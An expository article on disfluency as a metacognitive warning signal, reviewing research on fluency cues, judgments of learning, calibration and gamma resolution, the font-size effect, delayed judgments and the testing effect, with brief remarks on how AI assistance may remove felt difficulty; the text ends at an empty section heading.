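# Disfluency as a metacognitive warning signal, and what happens when AI assistance removes it

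## What is disfluency, and what would it warn people about?

Disfluency is the felt difficulty of a mental operation such as reading a sentence, recalling a name or solving a problem, and fluency is the felt ease. Psychologists study both because people rely on these feelings when they judge what they know, often without noticing.

A student reads a clear explanation of how vaccines produce immunity. Nothing makes her stop, and she closes the book sure that she has understood it. That evening a friend asks her how vaccines work. She gets as far as "the body makes antibodies" and cannot say what comes next. Koriat and Helstrup (2007), in *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, call this kind of mistaken confidence an "illusion of knowing", and note that students who have it may stop studying too soon and then be surprised by a low grade. If she had tried to explain the mechanism before closing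 the book, she would have run into the difficulty while she could still address it.

AI systems now supply such explanations on request, along with finished answers and drafts. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of students' exchanges with generative AI, argues that when an answer is fluent, nothing feels uncertain, so the user checks nothing. *The Metacognition Paradox* (Forshaw, 2026) makes a similar argument about AI agents. Three claims are easily confused: that AI help makes work feel easier, that people learn less with it, and that they become worse at judging what they know. Each could be true without the others. For example, a student might find her work easier and learn just as much, or learn less and realize that she is learning less.

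### Kinds of fluency

Reber, Fazendeiro and Winkielman (2002) distinguish three sources of ease in *Processing Fluency as the Source of Experiences at the Fringe of Consciousness*.

- **Perceptual fluency** is the ease of identifying what is physically there. A clear font or a strong contrast between letters and page raises it.
- **Conceptual fluency** is the ease of working with meaning. A coherent text has it. A famous counterexample is a 1972 passage about washing clothes, written in plain words without ever naming its subject, which readers struggle to follow.
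- **Retrieval fluency** is the ease with which something comes back from memory.

Reber and Greifeneder (2017), in *Processing Fluency in Education*, describe a classic experiment on retrieval fluency by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues. Participants recalled either six or twelve occasions on which they had behaved assertively, then rated how assertive they were. Twelve occasions are harder to recall than six. The people who recalled six rated themselves as more assertive, although the others had produced twice as many examples. Those who recalled twelve seem to have reasoned, without putting it into words, that a truly assertive person would not have had to search so hard.

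Researchers who study reasoning also examine *answer fluency*, the ease with which a first answer comes to mind. In *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency as metacognitive cues*, Thompson, Prowse Turner and colleagues separated answer fluency from the ease of reading the problem, and found that answer fluency reliably predicted people's "feeling of rightness". Ackerman and Thompson (2017) define that feeling as the degree to which the first solution that comes to mind feels right.

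Researchers usually measure answer fluency by speed, but response time includes both thinking of an answer and entering it. Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023) separated the two in *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*. Forty students gave a quick first answer to each of 48 syllogisms and rated on a seven-point scale how likely it was to be right. On half of the trials, the experimenters slowed the mouse pointer, which added about three seconds to the response. The ratings hardly changed (5.12 with the normal pointer, 5.10 with the slow one). But students felt slightly less sure when they took longer to *begin* moving the mouse, with an average correlation of −0.17. Confidence therefore seems to depend on how easily people think of an answer, and little on how easily they click on it. The weak correlation also suggests that speed is only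 part of what determines confidence.

The student with the vaccine book had plenty of perceptual and conceptual fluency, but her friend's question required retrieval, which she had not tried. People may not be able to tell which kind of ease they are feeling. Reber and colleagues describe an experiment with degraded shapes in which contrast affected how quickly people detected a shape, while symmetry affected how quickly they told shapes apart. Both contributed to the same impression of ease, and a person cannot tell from that impression alone where it came from.

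### Monitoring and control

Metacognition means judging one's own mental states and acting on those judgments. The standard description, from Nelson and Narens's *Metamemory* (1990), divides mental activity into an object level, where reading, memorising and recalling happen, and a meta-level, which keeps a running model of how that work is going. *Monitoring* is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level. *Control* is the flow back down, which can start, continue or end an activity. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening on a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Speaking gives the speaker no information about the other end, and likewise the meta-level needs monitoring to know the state of the activity it controls.

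In this model, a student preparing for an exam sets a target for how well she needs to know each item, allowing for what she expects to forget before the test. She studies an item and then judges how well she has mastered it. For an item she can currently recall, this is a *judgment of learning*, a prediction of how likely she is to remember it later. If the judgment reaches the target, she stops. If not, she spends more time on the item, perhaps with a different method, and judges again. Researchers disagree about how people make judgments of learning.

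Felt difficulty enters this loop at the monitoring step. Schwarz (2021), reviewing several decades of experiments, concludes that people can use ease and difficulty as information in their own right, and that these feelings can also influence which strategies they choose for processing what is in front of them.

None of this requires people to see their own minds accurately. Nelson and Narens compare introspection to a telescope. Early astronomers trusted what they saw through it, whereas a specialist in optics studies the telescope itself to find out where it distorts. Nelson and Narens treat people's reports about their own memories as the specialist treats the telescope. The distortions matter because a student decides when to stop studying based on how well she thinks she knows the material, whether or not she is right.

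### Three conditions for a useful warning

For disfluency to work as a warning that one does not know something, three things have to hold:

1. The person feels the difficulty.
2. The difficulty goes with not knowing. What feels hard tends to be what the person does not know, and what feels easy tends to be what she does.
3. The person acts on the feeling, for instance by rereading, by testing herself or by declining to answer.

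Any of these can fail while the other two hold.

People don't always notice that something is difficult to process. Reber and colleagues distinguish objective fluency, meaning fast or accurate processing, from the conscious experience of ease, which they think usually affects judgments without attracting attention. Their main exception is trouble with recall, since someone trying to come up with a twelfth memory knows that it is hard. According to *Relative Processing Fluency*, a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, effects on judgment depend less on the absolute level of ease than on a change in it, or on a departure from the level the person expected. If so, a difficult paragraph should stand out in an otherwise easy book, while a book that is easy throughout should give the reader little to notice.

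People have sensible grounds for treating difficulty as a sign that they don't know something. Esser, Lustig and Haider (2022), in *High fluency can improve recognition sensitivity based on learned metacognitive expectations*, explain that people cannot inspect the strength of a memory directly, but they can notice how easily they process something. In ordinary life, people quickly process what they have met often, so they learn to treat ease as a sign of a strong memory. That sign misleads them when something other than knowledge produces the ease.

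Small print can make people doubt words that they are just as likely to remember. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptual Fluency Affects Judgments of Learning Non-analytically and Analytically*, showed 28 undergraduates 56 Chinese words, half in 9-point type and half in 70-point type. The students identified the large words faster, in a median of 1.43 seconds against 1.75, and predicted a 64 percent chance of remembering them, against 51 percent for the small ones. They then recalled about 28 percent of each. The gap in predictions shouldn't be attributed entirely to how easy the words felt to read. Identification speed accounted for only about 6 percent of the effect of size on the predictions, though this may be too low because the students identified the words in one task and made their predictions in another. Some of the remaining effect may come from a belief that large words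 are easier to remember.

The small type is a false alarm because the words felt hard, but the students knew them no less well. Nothing felt hard to the vaccine student even though she did not know the material, which is a miss. Misses are worse for a learner, because a false alarm leads to some unneeded study, while a miss gives her no reason to study.

Finally, the person has to act on the feeling. Koriat and Helstrup report that learners normally spend more time on the items they judge difficult, as they should if the feeling works as a warning. But when the goal is easy, such as recalling only a few items from a list, or when time is short, people turn to the easier items instead. They have noticed the difficulty and judged it correctly, but they have reasons to leave the hard items alone. A person can also attribute the difficulty to something irrelevant, such as a noisy room, and carry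 on. Whether difficulty makes people think more carefully is a separate and contested question.

It can be hard for an observer to tell which condition has failed. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment in which people were supposed to keep studying each item until they were certain they would recall it. On the test they recalled 49 percent. They may have felt certain and been wrong, which would be a failure of monitoring, or they may have moved on without feeling certain, which would be a failure of control. Because the score alone doesn't show which happened, researchers ask people for explicit judgments and compare these with what they later remember.

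### Calibration and resolution

There are two ways to make that comparison. *Calibration* is how closely average confidence matches average performance. *Resolution* is how well confidence separates the items a person knows from the ones she does not.

Suppose a student studies four items and estimates her chances of recalling them at 90, 70, 50 and 30 percent. On the test she recalls the first and the third. Her average judgment is 60 percent and she recalled 50 percent, so her bias is 60 − 50 = +10 points, which means she is a little overconfident.

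The usual measure of resolution is the Goodman–Kruskal gamma coefficient, which works by comparing items in pairs. Take every pair made up of one item that she recalled and one that she forgot. If she gave the recalled item the higher judgment, the pair is *concordant*; if she gave it the lower judgment, the pair is *discordant*. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

gamma = (C − D) / (C + D).

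This example has four such pairs. The recalled item at 90 has a higher judgment than both forgotten items, which are at 70 and 30. The recalled item at 50 has a higher judgment than the forgotten item at 30 but a lower one than the forgotten item at 70. That makes C = 3 and D = 1, so gamma is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. A gamma of 1 means every recalled item got a higher judgment than every forgotten one, 0 means the judgments separate recalled from forgotten items no better than chance, and −1 means every recalled item got a lower judgment than every forgotten one.

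Gamma depends only on the order of the judgments, and bias only on their average, so either can change while the other stays the same. The table keeps the same test result and varies the judgments.

| Student's judgments | Item 1 (recalled) | Item 2 (forgotten) | Item 3 (recalled) | Item 4 (forgotten) | Bias | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 90 | 70 | 50 | 30 | +10 | 0.5 |
| Ten points lower throughout | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0.5 |
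| Too high, in the right order | 95 | 75 | 85 | 65 | +30 | 1 |
| Right on average, in the wrong order | 40 | 70 | 30 | 60 | 0 | −1 |

The two kinds of error cause different problems. The student in the third row knows exactly which items are weakest, but she may stop studying too early because everything seems nearly learned. The student in the last row has a fair idea of her overall score but would spend her remaining time on the wrong items. Resolution also matters during a test. Higham and Higham (2018), in *New improved gamma*, give the example of a multiple-choice exam that penalises wrong answers but not blanks. Two students with equal knowledge can get different scores because one is better at judging which answers to withhold.

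One measure can improve while another gets worse in real data too. Bröder, Navarro-Báez and Undorf (2025), in *Reducing cheap talk?*, tested whether money would make people's predictions more accurate. All participants earned money for recalling words from a list of 60, and one group could also earn up to five cents for each accurate prediction. In the first experiment, with 128 people, the extra payment improved gamma slightly, but it also raised predictions overall and left people substantially overconfident, which gamma alone would not have shown. In a second experiment, with 129 people, the overconfidence recurred but gamma did not improve.

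A change in how easy a text feels could affect either measure. If a smoother text adds ten points to a reader's confidence in everything, her calibration gets worse but her gamma stays the same. If she had been relying on differences in ease to tell what she knew from what she didn't, and the new text makes every part feel the same, her gamma should fall toward zero, even if her average confidence is right.

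Gamma also has weaknesses. It ignores ties, such as a recalled and a forgotten item given the same judgment, so coarse rating scales tend to inflate it. In an example from Higham and Higham, the same 50 judgments yield a gamma of 0.904 when sorted into ten confidence bands, 0.915 with five and 0.932 with two. Guessing is another problem, because someone who has no idea of the answer on a multiple-choice test will sometimes pick the right option, and her honest low confidence then counts against her. Vuorre and Metcalfe (2022), in *Measures of relative metacognitive accuracy are confounded with task performance*, warn that this artifact affects low performers differently from high performers. If one group has learned less than another, some of the difference in their resolution on such a test may therefore come from lucky guesses.

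## How do people judge what they have learned?

A student who has studied a word might give herself a 70 percent chance of remembering it later. According to the *direct-access* view, she bases this judgment of learning on the strength of the memory trace that studying left. The view easily explains why such judgments are usually better than chance, because the same trace would produce both the prediction and the later recall.

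Koriat (1997), in *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, set out the main alternative, the *cue-utilization* account. In his view, people infer how likely they are to remember something from cues that usually go with remembering, often without realizing it, because they cannot detect the strength of the memory trace itself. Their judgment will be right if what makes a word seem memorable also helps them recall it, and wrong if it doesn't.

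### Three kinds of cue

*Intrinsic* cues are features of the material itself. The pair "lips–kiss" looks easier to learn than "gate–bomb" because its words are related. *Extrinsic* cues concern the way someone studies, such as how often she sees a pair, how long it stays on the screen, or whether she forms a mental image linking the two words. *Mnemonic* cues come from the learner's experience while she studies, such as how smoothly she read the pair, how quickly she remembered the second word, or how her last attempt to recall it went. Fluency and disfluency are mnemonic cues.

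Intrinsic and extrinsic cues can affect a judgment in two ways. A student who has seen a word twice may reason that she will probably remember it, because she believes repetition helps memory. This is a theory-based inference. Or the second viewing may make the word easier to read, and she may judge by that ease without thinking about repetition. This is an experience-based inference. Either inference raises her judgment, so an experimenter can't tell from the judgment alone which one she made.

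People tend to give extrinsic cues too little weight. In Koriat's four experiments with word pairs, the difficulty of a pair affected predicted and actual recall to a similar degree, but extra repetitions and longer viewing times raised actual recall more than predicted recall. Kornell, Rhodes and colleagues (2011), in *The Ease of Processing Heuristic and the Stability Bias*, add that people often ignore future chances to study and how long it will be until the test.

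Koriat describes an experiment by Carroll, Nelson and Kirwan (1997) that is hard to reconcile with direct access, the view that people can detect the strength of their memories. Participants studied related word pairs until they had recalled each one correctly twice, and unrelated pairs until they had done so eight times. They later remembered the unrelated pairs better, but had predicted the opposite. If they had direct access, they should have favored the pairs they had practised more. Koriat concedes that a weak link between prediction and recall would not refute direct access, since recall also depends on things other than the strength of the memory at the time of the judgment, but in this experiment the link was reversed, not just weak.

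### Large print

If people judge their learning by cues, a cue that has almost nothing to do with memory should still be able to affect their judgments. Rhodes and Castel (2008) tested this with print size in *Memory Predictions Are Influenced by Perceptual Information*. Twenty psychology students saw nouns for five seconds each, half in 18-point type and half in 48-point. After each word, they rated their confidence that they would recall it, from 0 to 100. They then spent about five minutes writing down US states, to clear the last few words from their minds, and had four minutes to write down every word they could remember from the list. Their ratings averaged 61 for the large words and 49 for the small ones, but they recalled the two sizes about equally well.

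Four further experiments tried to remove this *font-size effect* or explain it away.

| Experiment | Students | What changed | Mean rating, small print | Mean rating, large print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Single words, one list | 48.6 | 60.8 |
| 2 | 28 | A second list after a first test (both lists averaged) | 36.3 | 42.7 |
| 3 | 28 | Word pairs, half of them related | 48.6 | 52.0 |
| 4 | 54 | A warning that size does not matter | 44.4 | 48.0 |
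| 5 | 18 | Ratings of forgetting (converted here to remembering) | 44.8 | 58.8 |

Print size made no detectable difference to recall in any of the experiments. In the second, the students learned from taking a test that they had been too confident. Their average rating fell from 47 on the first list to 32 on the second, much closer to the 20 percent or so that they recalled. Their calibration had improved, but they kept rating large words higher even though size did not predict recall.

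The third experiment gave students a much better cue, whether the words in a pair were related, and they rated related pairs at 75 and unrelated ones at 26. Larger print still added about three and a half points. Before the fourth experiment, students were told that the size of a word does not influence how well people remember it. The gap between large and small words shrank to less than four points but did not disappear. Afterwards, 17 of the 54 students said that size had influenced them. Those who denied any influence showed a gap of 3.3 points, only slightly smaller than the 4.3 points among those who said they had found large words more memorable. The fifth experiment tested whether students were just matching big words to big numbers by asking them to rate their chances of *forgetting* each word. They gave the large words lower numbers.

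In a sixth experiment, Rhodes and Castel printed half of the words in alternating capitals, as in "PiAnO", which makes them awkward to read at any size. Students expected to recall large words better than small ones when the lettering was normal, but not when it alternated. Rhodes and Castel conclude that students had taken ease of reading as a sign of easy recall. The odd capitals may also have drawn attention away from size, so this experiment alone doesn't establish that explanation. Ball (2014) notes that other researchers have reported a similar bias from the loudness of sounds.

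People are right that words in larger print are easier to remember, but they overestimate how much easier. In *Association and dissociation between judgments of learning and memory*, Chang and Brainerd (2022) pooled 93 experiments on judgments and 103 on memory. Larger print raised judgments by 0.38 and memory by 0.05, measured as Hedges's g, which is the difference between two averages in standard deviations. An earlier meta-analysis of 28 experiments by Luna and colleagues (2018) had put the benefit to memory at 0.08, though no single experiment had detected it.

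The effect on judgments also has narrow limits. In Chang and Brainerd's analysis, it was strongest for lists of unrelated single words (0.45), much weaker for pairs of unrelated words (0.14), and not reliable for sentences. It was large when people saw each word for half a second and small when they had eight seconds. It was also smaller when people made their judgments after a delay, and it disappeared when each person saw only one print size, although that last finding rests on only four results. These experiments therefore don't show that a clearly printed chapter makes its readers overconfident, because a chapter offers many other cues and a reader who sees the same type throughout has nothing to compare it with.

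### Do people feel the ease or apply a belief?

In Rhodes and Castel's experience-based explanation, large words feel easier to read, and people judge their learning by that feeling. According to Undorf (2017), Mueller, Dunlosky, Tauber and Rhodes (2014) found instead that the font-size effect does not rely on perceptual fluency. They argued that people believe large print helps memory and base their judgments on that belief.

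The experimenters first looked for a difference in how easily people processed large and small words, and did not find one. People decided equally quickly whether large and small strings of letters were real words, and they chose to study large and small words for equally long. In a second test, the experimenters announced whether the next word would be large or small and asked people to predict, before seeing it, how well they would remember it. People still expected to remember the large words better, even though they had not yet seen a word that could feel easy or hard to read.

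The first part depends on whether those tasks measure ease of reading. As Chang and Brainerd recount, Yang and colleagues (2018) objected that they measure it poorly because deciding whether letters form a word depends heavily on meaning. Yang's group used a task in which a word flickers on and off behind a mask, staying visible slightly longer each time, until the participant recognizes it. People recognized large words sooner, and this difference in speed accounted for 21 percent of the font-size effect in one experiment and 15 percent in another. Wang and colleagues' own figure was only 6 percent. They point out that Yang's group asked for each prediction right after the recognition task, which may have made people pay more attention to ease than they normally would.

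Yang's group also devised a way to measure belief without experience. Participants watched a replay of their own study session, with meaningless letters in place of the words, but thought it was another person's. They saw how large each item had been and how long it had taken to recognize, but could not feel how easy it was to read. Their predictions for the supposed other person depended on print size and not on recognition time. So people seem to have a belief about large print, but these participants showed no sign of one about speed. This suggests that when speed influenced their own judgments, it worked through feeling. Wang and colleagues object that differences in size may have hidden a belief about ease, because size and recognition time varied in the same replay.

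Very large print provides a cleaner test of whether people judge their learning by ease of reading, since letters that fill the screen are harder to read than letters of ordinary size. If people go by ease, their judgments should rise as print grows to a comfortable size and then fall. In *Metamemory and memory for a wide range of font sizes* (2019), Undorf and Zimdahl showed people words in 48 sizes, from 6 to 500 points, and judgments rose across the whole range. Chang and Brainerd found the same pattern when they sorted the experiments by which size was easier to read, counting 17 to 161 points as comfortable.

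| Sizes compared | Easier to read | Effect of larger print on judgments (g) | Effect on memory (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small and medium | The larger | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Two medium sizes | About equal | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Medium and very large | The smaller | 0.65 | 0.22 |

The effect of print size on judgments was greatest where the larger print was harder to read, and it grew with the difference in size. Ease of reading therefore can't fully explain it.

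People may hold this belief partly because they take large print to signal importance. Luna, Nogueira and Albuquerque, at the University of Minho, found that perceived importance accounted for 21 to 23 percent of the effect. In *How font size affects judgments of learning*, Su, Li and colleagues measured people's beliefs about print size before the memory task and found that the strength of the effect depended on those beliefs. They also found that beliefs about how easily one had processed a particular word played a role. This blurs the line between the two explanations, because a person can feel that a word was easy and then reason about what the ease means.

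The best evidence that both belief and felt ease affect these judgments comes from experiments that change people's beliefs. Wang and colleagues told one group of students that research shows people remember easily processed words better. They told another group the reverse, saying that harder words call for more effort. The first group rated large-print words at 57 and small-print words at 47. The second rated both at about 56. If only belief mattered, the second group should have rated the small-print words higher. One would expect equal ratings if the new belief and the felt ease had opposite effects, though some students may have doubted what they were told. In another experiment, people who believed that neither ease nor print size affects memory still rated large-print words about four points higher (48 versus 44).

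Print size may be a poor way to study the influence of feeling, since people already have a belief about it. Other ways of making words hard to read can produce a larger mismatch between expected and actual memory. Undorf describes an experiment by Besken and Mulligan (2013) in which some words appeared very briefly before a mask covered them, while others stayed intact. The masked words were harder to read, and people's judgments reflected this difficulty. They expected to remember these words less well than the intact ones, but remembered them better.

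### Study effort as a cue

Learners can also draw conclusions from their own behavior. If one word pair takes a student four attempts to learn and another takes one, she may expect to forget the first pair sooner. Koriat (2008) argues that she would usually be right, because people remember items better when they learned them easily. He proposes that people use this regularity when they judge their learning.

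Koriat, Maayan and Nussinson (2006) point to evidence that feelings can follow from behavior as well as guide it. On that account, a student works on a word, notices how long it is taking, and concludes that it is hard, whereas one might expect her to feel the difficulty first and then decide to spend longer. She learns something about her knowledge from the effort she has made. In Nelson and Narens's model, by contrast, control by itself gives the learner no information.

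People also use the time they need to solve a problem to judge whether they got it right. Zhou and Jia (2023), in *The Impact of Item Difficulty on Judgment of Confidence*, gave 37 students 36 visual pattern puzzles, with up to a minute for each, and asked after every answer how likely it was to be right. Students were less confident when they had taken longer, and solving time accounted for about 44 percent of the effect of a puzzle's difficulty on confidence. The average gamma correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.73, so students' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well. However, the students were judging answers they had already given, not predicting what they would remember.

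Effort is a good cue to learning when an item's difficulty determines how long it takes, but it misleads when something else sets the time. In Koriat's 1997 experiments, the experimenter decided how long each pair stayed on the screen, and longer viewing improved recall. A learner who took the extra time as a sign of poor learning would have been wrong. A student who lingers over a definition because she knows it will be on the exam would make the same mistake if she took the extra time as a sign of difficulty. The cue also depends on her doing the work herself. If a tutor or an AI system supplies the step where she would have got stuck, she finishes sooner, but her shorter working time does not show that the material was easy for her.

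### Do better learners judge better?

If people infer what they know from cues, someone can learn well but judge her learning poorly. Earlier studies often reported that good learners also judged their learning accurately, but many used multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses make weak learners' judgments look less accurate than they are.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors*, avoided this by pooling 43 experiments in which people had to recall the answers, with 2,406 participants in all. Within each experiment, they compared people's test scores with their gammas. People who remembered more had slightly poorer resolution, with a correlation of −0.10. Differences in test scores are associated with only about 1 percent of the variation in resolution, but 31 of the 43 experiments found a negative correlation.

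Because the same test supplied both figures, Hu and colleagues also measured them separately. In one task, 102 young adults studied 30 paintings and answered questions about them. In the other, they learned 20 Swahili words and predicted which ones they would remember. Half did the Swahili task first. Those who did better on the paintings had lower gammas on the Swahili words, with a correlation of −0.23. A larger experiment, with 481 people, again used one task for both measures and found a correlation of −0.27.

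Hu and colleagues attribute this to underconfidence about hard items. Good learners remembered many of the words they had expected to forget. Remembering a word that one rated low reduces gamma by definition, so this mostly shows where the errors lie, not why good learners make them. Hu and colleagues mention, but did not test, the possibility that good learners attend to the material and not to how well they are learning it.

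Weaker learners were slightly better than stronger ones at telling which words they knew, but they were worse calibrated because they were much too confident overall. In the experiment with 481 people, the weakest quarter overestimated their scores by 32 points, while the strongest quarter underestimated theirs by 13. Some of that contrast is statistical, because anyone with a very low score has more room to overestimate it.

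As participants in Koriat's experiments restudied the same list of word pairs, they became underconfident about how much they would remember, but their resolution improved. That is, they got better at telling which pairs they would remember and which they wouldn't. Koriat thinks they had begun to rely less on how hard the pairs looked and more on mnemonic cues, which reflect what a person has actually learned.

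### Can warnings and instruction correct the judgment?

If a mistaken belief leads people to overestimate how well they will remember words in large print, telling them the truth should correct the judgment. The effect of a feeling may be harder to correct, because a word can still feel easy to read after people learn that this ease doesn't predict memory.

Some results suggest that instruction can reduce the effect of font size on judgments. In Chang and Brainerd's analysis, the effect was 0.39 when experimenters gave no instruction and 0.02 when they told people that larger print is harder to process or remember. The lower figure comes from only six results, and some participants may have given the answers they thought the experimenters wanted. Telling people that size makes no difference was less effective in Rhodes and Castel's fourth experiment, where a small gap remained. Most of those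 students did not think that size had affected them, so they had no reason to correct for it.

People also wrongly expect to remember an object's location better when it is a usual one, such as a bathroom for a toothbrush, than when it is surprising, such as a kitchen. The Psychonomic Society's *Toothbrushes in the kitchen, beliefs, and memory* reports on a study in which correcting this belief reduced the error but did not eliminate it. The researchers considered two possible reasons. People may not fully give up the old belief, or they may accept the new one but fail to use it when they judge their own memory. Better explanations might help with the first problem. For the second, learners would need to remember the correction when the material feels easy.

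## When does the struggle to recall or explain reveal a gap?

If the student who read about vaccines had tried to explain how they work as soon as she finished the page, she might have repeated its last few sentences from short-term memory and felt reassured. The attempt is a better check once those sentences are no longer fresh, because that is closer to what she will have to do that evening.

### Judging after a delay

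Nelson and Dunlosky (1991) found that people judge their learning much more accurately if they wait. Gamma averaged about 0.38 when people judged each word pair right after studying it, and about 0.90 when they judged it several minutes later. Psychologists call this the *delayed-judgment effect*. Rhodes and Tauber (2011) found in a meta-analysis that it holds for many kinds of material and experimental designs.

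Waiting before judging your memory isn't enough by itself to reveal a gap. *Measuring Memory and Metamemory* (Spellman, Bloomfield and Bjork, 2008) describes a 1992 experiment by Dunlosky and Nelson in which people studied pairs such as "ocean–tree". Either immediately or after a delay, they saw the whole pair or just "ocean" and predicted whether they could produce the second word ten minutes later when shown only the first. Gamma, the correlation between predictions and later recall, was far higher when people judged after a delay *and* saw only the first word than in any other condition. Someone who sees the whole pair has no reason to search her memory for the second word.

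Most participants in Nelson and Dunlosky's 1991 experiment said that when they saw only the first word of a pair, they silently tried to recall the second. This suggests a simple explanation: almost anyone can recall the second word right after studying a pair, so success then does little to predict which pairs they will remember later. After a few minutes, success depends on long-term memory, as it will on the test.

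Spellman and Bjork objected in 1992 that the delayed judgment is itself a test, and that tests change memory. A person who recalls "tree" gives the pair a high rating, but recalling the word also makes her more likely to remember it later, so her prediction would be partly self-fulfilling.

To show how this could happen, Spellman and colleagues simulated people who try to recall each word before judging it. Each word pair has a strength from 0 to 100, the percentage chance of recalling it. A successful attempt raises the pair's strength halfway to 100, while a failed attempt leaves it unchanged. The simulated people also raise their judgment after a success and lower it after a failure.

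Take one pair with a strength of 38 and another with a strength of 52. By chance, the person recalls the weaker pair and fails to recall the stronger one. She rates the weaker pair at 72 and the stronger one at 23, which is the wrong way round. But recalling the weaker pair has raised its strength to 69, so it is now the more likely of the two to come back on the final test:

- The chance that she recalls only the pair she rated higher is 0.69 × 0.48, or about 33 percent.
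- The chance that she recalls only the pair she rated lower is 0.31 × 0.52, or about 16 percent.

Her mistaken judgment is therefore about twice as likely to count for her as against her when an experimenter calculates gamma.

Spellman and colleagues also show that a person with perfect insight would usually have a gamma below 1. Suppose she has learned 60 words, ten at each of six strengths from 0 to 100 percent, and she knows every strength exactly. She will still forget some words she rated at 80 and remember some she rated at 20. If she recalls exactly the expected number at each level, 760 concordant pairs and 60 discordant ones give a gamma of about 0.85. A gamma of 0.90 after a delay is therefore suspiciously high, although perfect insight would also produce a higher gamma if people knew most words either very well or hardly at all.

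A third explanation is that people use the rating scale differently after a delay. Immediate judgments cluster in the middle, but more than half of delayed judgments fall at the ends. Gamma ignores ties, so if a person rates most words either 0 or 100, many of the close comparisons she might have got wrong drop out. Weaver and Kelemen (1997), in *Judgments of Learning at Delays*, used simulations to test whether this shift could produce the effect, and Spellman and colleagues report that the shift accounts for some of it.

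Delayed self-testing is still useful despite these objections, because a student who tries to recall each definition after a break finds out which ones she cannot produce and strengthens the ones she can. The objections matter more for theory, because a high gamma after a delay doesn't prove that she has an accurate view of what she had learned before the attempt. In the simulation, she is also too pessimistic about words she fails to recall, since she rates the word with a strength of 52 at only 23.

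Other evidence also indicates that delayed judgments carry real information. In *The Mismeasure of Memory*, Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz (1998) point out that delayed judgments, unlike immediate ones, reflect the advantages of better study methods, such as spacing out repetitions or forming a mental image instead of repeating words by rote. *Do delayed judgements of learning reduce metamemory illusions?*, a meta-analysis by Luna and colleagues, found that waiting weakens the font-size effect but does not eliminate it. The researchers could not show that a delay reduced the effect of print size on which words people chose to restudy.

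### When the slow answers last longer

The ease of recalling something can mislead people when the later test requires a different kind of recall. Benjamin and colleagues asked 80 undergraduates 20 fairly easy trivia questions. The students pressed a key as soon as they had an answer, typed it in, and estimated their chance of writing that answer on a blank sheet 20 minutes later, without seeing the questions again. After labelling maps of US states for ten minutes, they wrote down all the answers they could remember.

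Benjamin and colleagues sorted each student's answers into four groups by speed. Answers in the fastest group took an average of 2.8 seconds, and those in the slowest took 10.0. Students expected to remember their fast answers better, but they remembered the slow ones better.

| Relationship | Average gamma |
|---|---|
| Longer response time and higher prediction | −0.35 |
| Longer response time and later recall | +0.13 |
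| Higher prediction and later recall | −0.04 |

The last row shows that the predictions were almost useless for telling which answers a student would remember. They were not strongly reversed, because slow answers were only weakly linked to better recall and other factors also influenced the predictions.

Benjamin and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing two kinds of memory. Answering a trivia question draws on *semantic* memory, or general knowledge. Listing the answers afterwards draws mainly on *episodic* memory, the memory of particular events, such as having answered each question. A student who spends ten seconds searching for an answer has a richer experience to remember than one who answers at once. The students correctly noticed how easily the facts came to mind, but they used that ease to predict how well they would later list the answers, which depends mainly on the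 other kind of memory.

The experimenters did not control how quickly students answered, so the predictions might have reflected how well students knew each fact rather than how fast they recalled it. Benjamin and colleagues reply that if this knowledge had also helped with the final test, students should have remembered the fast answers best. They add that people are usually right to treat quick recall as a good sign. If the final test had asked the same 20 questions again, students would probably have done best on the ones they had answered quickly.

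### Desirable difficulties

The psychologist Robert Bjork uses the term *desirable difficulties* for conditions that make studying harder or slower but help people remember the material later. Spacing out study sessions and testing oneself are two examples. Not every difficulty is desirable. The students who read words in 9-point type found them harder to identify but remembered them no better than words in large type. A difficulty helps when overcoming it involves mental work that strengthens the memory, such as searching for an answer.

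Desirable difficulties complicate the idea of disfluency as a warning. A student who tests herself will find studying harder than one who rereads, and may conclude that she is learning less when she is learning more.

Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, compared rereading with testing. In their first experiment, 120 undergraduates read two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters, for seven minutes each. They then spent seven minutes rereading one passage and seven minutes writing down everything they could remember of the other. They received no feedback on their recall.

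Five minutes later, students recalled 81 percent of the passage they had reread and 75 percent of the one they had practiced recalling. Students who took the final test after two days recalled 54 and 68 percent, and those who took it after a week recalled 42 and 56 percent. This improvement in later memory from taking a test is called the *testing effect*. Seeing the material again cannot explain it, because rereading exposed students to the entire passage, while the test exposed them only to what they could already recall.

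In the second experiment, 180 students each learned one passage over four periods. One group studied it in all four, another studied three times and took one test, and a third studied once and took three tests. Everyone then predicted how well they would remember the passage in a week, on a scale from 1 (not very well) to 7 (very well). Half of the students took the final test five minutes later and half after a week.

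| Schedule | Times read | Predicted memory (1–7) | Recall after 5 minutes | Recall after 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four study periods | 14.2 | 4.8 | 83% | 40% |
| Three study periods, one test | 10.3 | 4.2 | 78% | 56% |
| One study period, three tests | 3.4 | 4.0 | 71% | 61% |

The students who only reread were the most confident and remembered the least after a week. Their confidence would have been justified if the test had come five minutes after they studied. The students who took three tests had read the passage about a quarter as often, but they forgot far less of it. The two groups that took tests did not differ reliably in their predictions or in what they recalled after a week.

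The second experiment gave the tested group more time with the passage. Study periods lasted five minutes and tests lasted ten, so the group that took three tests spent 35 minutes on the passage and the group that only reread it spent 20. Extra time can't be the whole explanation, though, because testing still helped in the first experiment, where study and test periods were equally long.

These ratings compare groups of students who used different methods, so they don't show whether a student who took a test could tell which parts of the passage she knew. A typical student in the last group left out about 30 percent of the passage on each of her three tests. Unlike a student who only reread, she had a chance to notice what she was struggling to remember. Difficulty in recalling can therefore help a student identify *which* material needs more work, even though it can mislead her about whether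 testing works better than rereading.

### Trying to explain how something works

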